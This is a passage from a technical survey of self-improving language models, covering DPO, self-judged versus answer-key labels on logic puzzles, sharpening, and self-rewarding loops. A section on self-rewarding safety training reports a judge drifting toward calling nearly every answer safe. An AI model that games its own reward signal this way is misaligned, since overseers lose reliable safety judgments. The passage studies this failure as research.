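Iterative DPO doubled the model's average score but finished last among the methods. About two thirds of its gap to GRPO came from Minerva Math, and it matched PPO on OlympiadBench. The researchers ran it with the code from the February experiment and the other methods with a different framework, so the loss function may not explain the whole gap.

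They also found that most of GRPO's advantage over simpler reinforcement learning comes from ignoring problems on which every attempt is wrong. DPO ignores these too, so this can't explain GRPO's lead over DPO. DPO's less frequent sampling could explain it, since Lanchantin and colleagues found the two methods about equal when DPO's answers were at most 100 steps old. But Tu and colleagues matched reinforcement learning with six rounds, so these results don't establish how often the model must write new answers.

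Some developers use both methods in turn. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning follows DPO because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers.

### Why old answers may cost more as errors change

Suppose a model often answers £24 to the earlier problem about twelve pens. Offline training uses pairs in which £24 is the rejected answer, and the model soon stops giving it. The model now correctly divides the pens into four lots, but sometimes multiplies by three instead of two and gets £12. It learns little more from the old pairs because their margin is now large. None of them has £12 as the rejected answer, because the starting model never made that mistake. In online training, the model would write new answers, including £12, and checking them against the answer key would show that £12 is wrong.

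In the example with three answers, if training pushes most of the probability onto the third answer, the shift would not be visible in an offline data set. In online training, the model would give that answer nine times out of ten, and a reliable judge could reject it. *The Importance of Online Data* analyses this difference mathematically in terms of coverage, which is roughly how much of the range of possible answers the training data includes.

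The experiments show that fresher answers help, but it is still a conjecture that they help because the model's errors change during training. Lanchantin and colleagues write only that offline DPO "likely" lags because it is offline, and Ivison and colleagues that fixed data "may limit exploration". Neither study tracked which mistakes appeared or disappeared during training. Pang and colleagues had earlier found that a second round with new solutions helped more than doubling the first round's pairs, which fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly. If errors do change, they must change slowly enough in mathematics that answers up to 100 steps old are still useful.

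Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain in mathematics and about two fifths of it in chat, so there is also no sign that old answers hurt reasoning more than chat. The comparison is rough because the chat runs went through the same 1,000 prompts up to 48 times, which gave the offline model more opportunity to learn all it could from its old answers.

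## Self-judging against true labels on logic puzzles

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the source of the labels fixed and varied the training method. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues instead used the same offline DPO recipe throughout and took the labels either from the model itself or from an answer key. The difference between the two results measures how much worse a model performs when it is trained on its own judgments instead of the true labels.

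### Knights and Knaves

Most of the experiments use puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. One puzzle has two inhabitants, Zoey and Oliver. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then Oliver is a knave, and both halves of his statement are false, since he isn't a knight and Zoey isn't a knave. An "if and only if" statement with two false halves is true, but a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave. Her statement is then false, which makes Oliver a knight, and his statement is true.

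Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built the data set with a program that generates such puzzles and solves them. A solution has to make this formula true:

$$(B_1\Leftrightarrow S_1)\wedge(B_2\Leftrightarrow S_2)\wedge\dots\wedge(B_N\Leftrightarrow S_N)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $B_i$ is true if person $i$ is a knight, and $S_i$ is that person's statement. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies everyone. A random guess would solve one in four two-person puzzles and one in 256 eight-person puzzles.

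Rashtchian and colleagues trained mostly on puzzles with two or three people and tested on 800 puzzles with two to eight, to see whether training on easy puzzles carries over to harder ones. In the averages below, each group size counts equally.

### How the model labels its own solutions

The basic method, SimpleSE (SE stands for self-evolution), gives one model two roles:

1. As the generator, it writes eight solutions to each puzzle.
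2. As the verifier, it reads the puzzle and one solution, looks for contradictions and missed cases, and declares the solution correct or incorrect. It does this 16 times for each solution.
3. A program accepts the solution if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, this takes ten of the 16.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer an accepted solution to a rejected one.

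Unlike the votes in ScPO, the repeated verdicts all concern a single solution, and they require a lot of computation, at 128 verdicts per puzzle. As in ScPO, a high threshold can leave too few pairs to train on. As a rule of thumb, the researchers recommend using extra computation for more verdicts before using it for more solutions.

In the comparison with true labels, the model still writes every solution, and a program checks each one against the known solution. The answer key therefore adds only whether each solution is right or wrong. The lay summary of *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* describes the alternative to self-judging as training on human-labelled or expert-written examples, which would give the model much more information than right-or-wrong labels.

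### Comparing equal numbers of rounds

The table shows accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Self-judged | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round, 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| One round, 2–5 people mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| Two stages, 2–3 people and then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Two rounds, 2–3 people | 43.3% | – |
| Three rounds, 2–3 people | 44.1% | – |

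Training on true labels beat self-judging by 5.9 points after one round and by 8.5 points after two stages. In both cases, self-judging produced about three fifths of the gain from true labels. Starting with the easy puzzles helped with either kind of label, so ordering puzzles by difficulty doesn't make up for a weak judge.

Rashtchian and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points between self-judging and true labels. The upper figure seems to come from comparing one self-judged round (40.7%) with two stages of true labels (53.3%), which exaggerates the gap. They also say three self-judged rounds come close to one round with true labels, but that comparison understates the gap because it gives self-judging more rounds.

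The self-judged scores in the table are the best of four thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.8. The choice of threshold mattered little in the first round, since the lowest score was 38.4%. In the third round, a threshold of 0.5 raised the score from 43.3% to 44.1%, but the other three lowered it to between 40.4% and 42.6%. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know which threshold to use, so they couldn't rely on the third round to help.

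The researchers also combined self-judged and true labels. A self-judged round on the easy puzzles followed by a round with true labels on the harder ones reached 53.3%, the same score as true labels in both rounds, so the noisy labels in the first round did no lasting harm. Using the easy puzzles again in the second round gave 53.2%. When the self-judged round came after the one with true labels, it raised the score from 46.6% to 48.0% at best, and lowered it at two of the four thresholds.

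Rashtchian and colleagues suggest that developers with little labelled data could train on it first and use self-judging afterwards. Their own results favour self-judging first, at least for this model and these puzzles.

### Pairs from revised solutions

RevisionSE, another of their methods, also uses the verifier's explanation of what is wrong with a solution. The generator revises the solution in response, for up to four rounds. When the verifier rejects one version and accepts the next, the two form a preference pair, with the accepted version as the chosen solution. One round of RevisionSE brought Gemma 3 4B to 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for SimpleSE.

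Revision can also make a correct solution wrong. The 4B model's first solution was correct on 59 of 100 sampled training puzzles. A single revision made 12 of these wrong and corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones, leaving 74 correct. For the 1B model, revision made about as many solutions wrong as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles.

### The effect of model size

The scores below are for one round of training.

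| Model | Before | SimpleSE | RevisionSE | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The 1B model gained 0.6 points at the best threshold and got worse at the other three. Its scores before training were close to chance at every level of difficulty, so it was probably guessing. Calling each person a knight or a knave at random would solve about 7% of the puzzles. Training on true labels still helped the model, so it could learn from its own solutions when the labels were reliable.

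The 12B model with revision came within a point of the result with true labels, which is within the variation the researchers report between measurements. But true labels raised this model's score by only 6.1 points, so the gap would have been small even if self-judging had produced no gain. The run with true labels also didn't use revised solutions. If revision produces more useful pairs, combining it with true labels might have given a score higher than 53.6%.

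The higher a model's accuracy before training, the larger the share of the possible gain RevisionSE achieved, though four models are too few to establish a rule. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained far less from self-judging than the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

Rashtchian and colleagues attribute the difference between the 1B and 4B models to the verifier. They had each model judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Before training, the models had similar accuracy, with the 4B model judging 55 of the 100 correctly and the 1B model 51. But the 4B model accepted 26 of the correct solutions and the 1B model only 16, and only accepted solutions can be marked as chosen. After SimpleSE training, the 4B model judged 72 correctly and the 1B model 57.

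A ten-point gain in accuracy is surprising with a verifier so close to chance. When accepted and rejected solutions from this sample are paired at random, only the accepted one is correct in about 30% of pairs, and only the rejected one in about 20%. In the rest, both are right or both are wrong. The study has no control run with random labels, which would show how much of the gain depends on the verdicts.

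Some of the improvement might not depend on correct labels. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B by ordinary supervised training on puzzle answers that each misidentified at least one person, and its accuracy on new puzzles still rose. But those answers still identified some people correctly, and the same training didn't help the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Random labels in DPO would also give the model no consistent direction. Alternatively, the verifier may be better than a sample of 100 suggests.

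Part of the gap between self-judging and true labels may also come from the wording of the verifier's instructions. On 60 puzzles, the verifier was less accurate with instructions written specially for Knights and Knaves than with any of three general-purpose versions. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy was 68% with the special instructions and 90% with the best general ones.

*The Self-Verification Cliff* provides evidence from mathematics that the gap may not close as models improve, although the 12B result might suggest that it will. The stronger of the models tested had a larger gap between the problems it solved in at least one attempt and those where it picked a correct attempt. A stronger model from another family closed 3.5 points of the gap when it chose among the attempts, but a weaker one chose worse than the generator.

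### Training on open-ended problems

Rashtchian and colleagues also trained on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions without a checkable answer. They tested the trained models on standard benchmarks, including TabMWP, which has word problems based on tables.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 90.6% |
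| MATH500 | 75.8% → 77.4% | 73.5% → 76.0% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7% → 55.1% | 49.7% → 51.5% |
| TabMWP | 84.5% → 87.4% | 91.9% → 92.3% |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0% → 33.2% | 18.1% → 17.6% |

The small drop on GSM8K means little, especially because Gemma's starting score comes from Google's own report rather than the same evaluation. Doubling the training data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs brought little further gain, and scores on TabMWP and Knights and Knaves fell slightly.

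The last row shows how much the training problems matter. The same method raised Gemma's score on the puzzles by 9.7 points after training on puzzles, but by only 2.2 points after training on OpenThoughts3. The researchers think the gain was smaller mainly because the verifier can't reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones on open-ended problems. They acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of changing the prompts, because without an answer key for the new problems they couldn't measure the verifier's mistakes or train on true labels for comparison.

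Their other measurements don't clearly support the explanation. Gemma 3 4B judged 81% to 89% of MATH solutions correctly, depending on the instructions, but only 53% to 60% of the puzzle solutions, yet the puzzles produced larger gains. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the model gets most MATH problems right, so a verifier that accepted every solution would do well. MATH problems are also easier to check than proofs. But more accurate judging doesn't guarantee a larger gain, and a model that already solves 89% of GSM8K has little room to improve there.

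### The sharpening hypothesis

A model can't gain information about the world by training on its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how it might improve anyway. They suggest that the generation–verification gap exists because finding the best of all possible answers takes far more computation than scoring one. Training can make that answer the model's usual response, which saves the search. They call this sharpening and define a sharpened model as one that approximately gives

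$$\hat{\pi}(x)\approx\arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is any score the original model can compute for its own answers, and arg max picks the answer with the highest score. A model judge's grade is one example, and a majority vote can serve as another.

Most of their theory uses the simplest score, the log-probability of the answer. With the same penalty β as in RLHF, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Suppose β is 1 and a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Squaring and rescaling turns these into about 66%, 24% and 11%. Accuracy rises by 16 points if the first answer is correct, but falls by six if the second is. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

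Sharpening by sampling also depends on how often the model gives the best answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the original model's probability of giving the best answer. If p is one in a thousand, the model needs on the order of a thousand samples to find that answer. A method that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid needing so many samples under some conditions.

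In one experiment, a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-Mini, learned from the most probable of 50 answers to each problem. Compared with always picking the most likely next token, this raised accuracy by about 19% in relative terms on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. For other models, choosing the sample with the highest log-probability sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because short answers tend to have higher probabilities and leave out the reasoning.

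If self-judging mainly sharpens the model, single answers should improve while pass@k at large k stays about the same. Rashtchian and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 3 4B:

| Self-judged rounds | Puzzles, pass@1 | Puzzles, pass@32 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
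| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

The result fits the hypothesis, but neither test is ideal for checking it. With 32 attempts, random guessing would solve about 60% of the puzzles at least once, so much of the 78% may be luck. On MATH500, 94% leaves little room for improvement. The study also doesn't report pass@32 after training on true labels, so it can't show that true labels would have raised pass@32 more.

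Some experiments suggest that training on checked answers might not give a model new reasoning abilities. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the reasoning paths of models trained with checkable rewards were all already present in the base models. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own short text-editing programs, keeping only those an exact checker had confirmed. The trained model solved more tasks within eight attempts, but the original solved more within 64, in all four training runs.

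The advantage of true labels on the puzzles may therefore also come from sharpening, since they identify correct solutions more reliably than the model does. A perfect judge choosing among 32 of the original model's solutions would reach 78%, while three self-judged rounds reached 44.1% and two stages of true labels reached 53.3%. The original model could thus produce many more correct solutions to learn from than self-judging made use of.

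Small changes in pass@k are also easy to misread. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of a set of competition problems, then tested the unchanged model again. The second time, it solved seven of the 25 problems it had previously failed on all 128 attempts.

They then compared self-training with learning from a stronger model, using 22 problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Learning from the stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the problems, while three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two. One of the three kept only solutions with the correct final answer, so better labels alone did little to help the model on problems it rarely or never solved. On the ten problems the model had never solved, the evidence was inconclusive.

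There is some evidence on the other side. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a method without true labels raised pass@32 by 33.3 points on problems the starting model had never solved in its samples. Part of this gain could be luck, as the repeated test of Qwen3-8B shows. But the trained model also had a higher pass@k than the original at every k in a fresh set of 64 samples, which would be unexpected from sharpening alone.

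Help from a teacher seems a more dependable way to extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability, has a teacher provide guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but the teacher supplies outside information, which a closed loop excludes.

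## What happens when the self-assigned labels are wrong

Rashtchian and colleagues compared a model's own labels with true ones on the logic puzzles. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, varied the share of wrong labels step by step. They also tested how much of the damage comes from the wrong labels and how much from letting a model trained on them keep judging its own answers.

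### Self-reward fidelity

The main task is safety. The model writes five answers to each question and judges whether each one is safe. If the question has a harmful purpose, only a direct refusal counts as safe. DPO then trains the model for three rounds to prefer an answer it judged safe to one it judged unsafe. Answer quality is the share of the model's answers that GPT-5, the outside judge, accepts.

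Self-reward fidelity is the agreement between the model's verdicts on its own answers and the outside judge's:

$$\text{SRF} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,1-|o(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the outside judge's score and $r_\theta$ is the model's own score, both between 0 and 1. When the scores are yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree.

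High fidelity, or frequent agreement with GPT-5, can be misleading because it depends on the answers as well as the judge. Llama-3.1-8B started with a fidelity of 84.8% and an answer quality (the share of answers GPT-5 rated safe) of 89.9%. A judge that called every answer safe would have had a higher fidelity, 89.9%, without detecting any unsafe answers. Fidelity can also rise just because the answers get safer.

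### Changing the labels in the first round

Trained on its own labels, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 89.9% to 92.2% in answer quality, and its fidelity rose to 91.1%. When the researchers corrected some of the wrong labels, quality reached 95.6%. The model's own labels produced about two fifths of the gain achieved with the corrected set. GPT-5 identified the wrong labels and also graded the final answers, so part of the extra gain may come from learning GPT-5's standards.

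The researchers lowered fidelity by flipping a random share of the correct labels. Flipping 5% of them reduced fidelity to 80.6%, and the gain after three rounds shrank to 0.3 points. Flipping 15% reduced it to 72.1%, and quality fell by 13.3 points. They flipped labels only in the first round, so the later losses came from labels the model assigned without interference.

### The frozen judge

Wrong labels would also harm a model with a separate, unchanging judge. To measure that harm separately, Zhu and colleagues repeated each experiment with the same first round. After that round, the model kept training and writing new answers, but a frozen copy of the original model judged them. The table gives changes in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round figures are the total change minus the later change.

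| Fidelity of the first-round labels | First round (shared) | Next two rounds, changing judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Quality was 72.1% after the first round, which did almost no visible harm. It then fell by 12.8 points when the judge kept changing and by 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. A developer who looked only at the answers after one round would have had little reason to stop.

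The mix of pairs makes the small first-round loss less surprising. Suppose 90% of the answers are safe and the judge is wrong 28% of the time, equally often on safe and unsafe answers. The chosen answer is then safe and the rejected one unsafe in about 21% of the pairs, and the reverse is true in only about 3%, so correct pairs outnumber reversed ones by about seven to one. In most of the remaining pairs, both answers are safe, so the model learns little about safety from them. At 17% fidelity, however, most labels are reversed, and DPO is in effect training the model to give unsafe answers. The collapse to 11.6% in that run is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ordinary judging mistakes.

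The first round can damage the judge because the same parameters produce both the answers and the verdicts. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on answers, $L_J$ a loss that measures errors in judging, and $\eta$ the size of the training step, a small step changes $L_J$ by about

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_J,\; g\rangle$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the answers also improves the judging. If wrong labels turn $g$ far enough away, the same step makes the judging worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this for only one step, and the evidence that the damage builds up over several rounds comes from the frozen-judge runs.

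A changing judge isn't harmful in itself. When no labels were flipped, the run with the changing judge finished at 92.2% and the run with the frozen judge at about 91.5%, a difference too small to show that either is better.

The smaller Llama-3.2-3B collapsed without any flipped labels. In three rounds, its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and its fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. The two final figures would be this close if the judge had come to call nearly every answer safe, much as the Meta-Rewarding judge drifted towards giving full marks, but the averages alone can't prove that it did. With CREAM, which gives less weight to labels when successive models disagree, quality still fell to 56.4%. The model improved for a round or two only when the researchers corrected enough first-round labels to raise fidelity to about 80%.

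Another test on this model supports the view that the judge causes the decline. At each training step, the researchers halved the part of the update that would have changed the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. Quality then ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, though still below its starting point. The change also made the updates smaller, which could account for some of the effect.

### Results on ARC and MMLU-Pro

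Zhu and colleagues also trained models on questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, trained for three rounds on its own unaltered labels.

| Test | Answer quality | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 62.4% → 69.6% | 89.4% → 91.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.2% → 34.6% | 78.5% → 79.4% |

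The gain of 7.2 points on MMLU-Pro is large for self-judging outside chat. This may be because the judge was instructed to determine the correct answer independently and reject any answer it couldn't establish as correct, which the original five-point rubric didn't require. However, the judge could reply only yes or no, so it couldn't write out its working. The gain on ARC is small enough that chance may explain much of it. The ARC scores are also strangely low, given that Llama 3 started at 80.1% in the CREAM experiment. The researchers kept only the questions from each data set, so the model may have answered without seeing the options.

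The Llama models were less stable. On MMLU-Pro, their fidelity fell from round to round even though nobody had tampered with the prompts or labels.

These runs show that self-judging can raise or lower scores on knowledge and reasoning, but the researchers flipped labels and froze the judge only on the safety task. Better labels probably lead to better models on other tasks too, since true labels also beat self-judging on the logic puzzles. But the label accuracy below which training does harm almost certainly varies by task. Gemma 3 4B gained nearly ten points in one round on the puzzles, even though it judged only about 55% of its solutions correctly, on a rough estimate from the sample of 100 verdicts. On the safety task, Llama-3.1-8B got worse even with 76% of its labels correct.

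Part of the reason is that how good a given fidelity is depends on what the judge would have scored by accepting every answer. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B's judge had a fidelity of 89.4%, compared with 62.4% if it had accepted every answer. On the safety task, Llama's judge did worse than one that accepted everything. The kind of mistake may matter too. A wrong safety label can teach a general habit, such as complying with harmful requests, which then affects every answer and perhaps every verdict, while a wrong label on an arithmetic problem may reward an error that rarely comes up elsewhere. This is a conjecture, but it fits the experiment with step-by-step judging in mathematics, where the judge's accuracy hardly changed in three rounds.

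### A guarantee for one kind of self-reward

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem to reach a more optimistic conclusion. They prove a bound for repeated self-rewarding and interpret it as showing that the loop stabilises a model and overcomes a poor start. Their reward, however, is the model's own log-probability:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

In each round, the model writes two answers to each of $n$ prompts. Training then fits β times the difference between the answers' log-ratios, taken relative to the current model, to the difference between their rewards. The ideal result is the sharpened model of Huang and colleagues. The theorem requires β to be at most about 1/√n, so for 100 prompts it could be 0.1. With that β, the answer that started at 50% in the earlier sharpening example would reach 99.6% after one ideal round, whether or not it was correct.

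The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The ideal result of each round is among the models that training can produce.
- For every prompt and in every round, the model's most likely answer has a probability of at least $c$.
- The log-probability of that answer is always at least $\gamma$ higher than that of the next most likely one.

After $T$ rounds, with high probability,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

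The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model assigns its most likely answer, $y_T^*$, a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The sign ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the initial model through $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability the initial model assigns to its most likely answer. A model that spreads its probability over many answers has a large $\kappa_0$. Fu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case a single round leaves the most likely answer's probability at or below 50% on a share of prompts that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

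Their claim that repetition overcomes a poor start rests on the term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including the initial model's, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. This means $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. An unsure initial model also makes $c$ small, which keeps $A$ large however often the loop runs.

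The bound is also too weak to be useful for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is about one in 38,000. With $\gamma$ at 1 and $\delta$ at 0.5, the bound falls below 100% only when each round uses more than about 150,000 prompts, even without the omitted factors. The original self-rewarding experiment used a few thousand pairs. Fu and colleagues work out a detailed version for a simple linear model and acknowledge that extending the guarantees to full Transformers, the networks behind current language models, remains an open problem.

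The theorem doesn't cover a judge's score, because the proof depends on the most likely answer also having the highest reward. A rubric or a safety verdict can favour an answer the model rarely writes. Fu and colleagues nevertheless cite experiments with other rewards as support, saying that performance improved quickly and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. But in one of these, the original experiment, the model was scored by rubric and the win rate rose almost equally in both rounds. Another, by Xiong and colleagues, took the training reward from an answer key.

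The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues. It limits how often a model has low confidence in its top answer, while their experiment measured whether an outside judge accepted the answers. A model that confidently gives unsafe or wrong answers satisfies the bound. Similarly, when the reward was a majority vote, agreement could rise while accuracy fell.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report a closer test of the theorem's reward in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, using reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They tested rewards based on votes and on several measures of confidence, including the log-probability of an answer averaged over its length. With each reward, performance first rose and then fell. The timing depended mainly on how well the initial model's confidence matched correctness, and tuning the training settings didn't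 prevent the fall. Training on small sets of problems did, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. They also tested self-verification as a reward, which relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. Performance then kept improving without a collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. They did not study general self-rewarding schemes such as the original rubric-based loop.

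## Which design choices explain the difference

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lost 2.6 points on GSM8K in the original self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues. A Llama 2 model of the same size gained 26 points in Pang and colleagues' loop, which used an answer key. The loops differed in the source of their labels, but also in their prompts, loss and number of pairs. The table lists these choices for the main experiments. Gains are in percentage points from the start of preference training. Chat gains are changes in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, except in the first row, which has no correction for length.

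| Experiment | Label source | Prompts | Loss | Unit judged | Sampling | Chat gain | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Own score | Chat | DPO | Whole answer | New each round | +10.5 | GSM8K −2.6 |
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Own score | Chat | DPO | Whole answer and judgement | New each round | +14.0 | – |
| Self-consistent internal rewards, Mistral 7B | Own score and log-ratio | General | DPO with a consistency term | Whole answer | New each round | +14.1 | GSM8K −0.1 |
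| CREAM, Llama 3 | Own log-ratio | Mixed, with GSM8K and ARC | DPO with partly swapped labels | Whole answer | New each round | – | GSM8K +3.3 |
| Step judging, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Own comparisons | Mathematics | DPO on steps | One step | New each round | – | MATH +3.8 |
| Yes-or-no judging, Qwen3-4B | Own verdict | MMLU-Pro | DPO | Whole answer | New each round | – | MMLU-Pro +7.2 |
| Puzzles, Gemma 3 4B | Own verdicts | Logic puzzles | DPO | Whole answer | Offline | – | Puzzles +9.7 |
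| Puzzles, Gemma 3 4B | Answer key | Logic puzzles | DPO | Final answer | Offline | – | Puzzles +15.6 |
| ScPO, Llama 3 8B | Majority vote | Mathematics | Weighted DPO with NLL | Final answer | New each round | – | GSM8K +22.7 |
| Answer-key loop, Llama 2 70B Chat | Answer key | Mathematics | DPO with NLL | Final answer | New each round | – | GSM8K +26.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer key | Mathematics | DPO | Final answer | Offline | – | Math500 +6.3 |
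| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer key | Mathematics | DPO | Final answer | Online | +4.2 | Math500 +11.3 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | Chat | DPO | Whole answer | Offline | +7.4 | – |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | Chat | DPO | Whole answer | Online | +30.8 | Math500 −12.4 |

In this table, no model that judged its own answers gained ten points in reasoning. The four larger gains all came from models trained with an answer key or a majority vote, on prompts of the same kind as the test. The starting models matter too. ScPO began with a model that had not been trained to answer questions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained intensively in mathematics and had less left to gain. Comparing two rows therefore shows the effect of one choice only if nearly everything else is the same, which is true of few pairs.

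### How well models recognise their own mistakes

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation–verification gap an exact definition. A model writes answers, judges them, and keeps or gives more weight to the ones it judges better. The gap is the resulting change in quality:

$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_w) - J(\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average quality of the model's answers, for example the share that are correct, and $J(\pi_w)$ is the average after the answers are reweighted using the model's own judgements. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to some problems are correct, and 55% of the answers it accepts are correct. The gap is 15 points, and accuracy on these problems would rise by that much if training taught the model to reproduce the accepted answers exactly.

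A judge can be accurate without producing a gap, for example by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right.

Song and colleagues found no gap between small models' ability to check answers and their ability to produce them. In larger models, the gap relative to the remaining room for improvement grew with the amount of pretraining computation. The gap was close to zero on trivia questions, presumably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. It disappeared after two or three rounds of self-improvement.

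Several earlier studies, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models struggled to evaluate their own mathematical solutions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, summarise the criticism that self-correction might work no better than a majority vote and that the reported gains often came from a poor first answer.

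Jiang and colleagues then tested 14 models on four tasks. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then picked the best one. The researchers scored that answer and another drawn at random from the same set. The table shows the average score for the random answer, followed by the average for the model's pick.

| Model | GSM8K | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 44.0% → 46.2% | 4.87 → 4.75 |
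| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5% → 36.6% | 6.65 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.9% → 77.9% | 6.31 → 6.45 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.2% → 92.8% | 7.60 → 7.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% → 94.3% | – |

Choosing produced a statistically reliable gain in only two of more than fifty comparisons, both on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Adding more examples to the prompt didn't consistently change this.

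These results don't fit the idea that models judge chat well and mathematics poorly. Llama 2 70B, the base model in the original self-rewarding experiment, chose slightly better than at random on GSM8K and slightly worse than at random on MT-Bench, though both differences could be chance. It later became good at ranking chat answers partly because it was trained on examples of grading. It had no comparable examples of checking arithmetic, and its rubric didn't include that task.

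The test was also harder than the task in a self-rewarding loop. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the loop only has to rank a better answer above a worse one, and it can take the two from the top and bottom of a larger set. When they made wrong GSM8K answers easier to spot by multiplying or dividing them by 100, every model they tested got better at choosing. Plausible mistakes are harder to spot, and they are the kind a model is likely to make.

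Newer models judge better. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists results on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers it didn't write and guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.7% | 49.8% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 97.2% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 96.6% | 76.1% | 87.5% |
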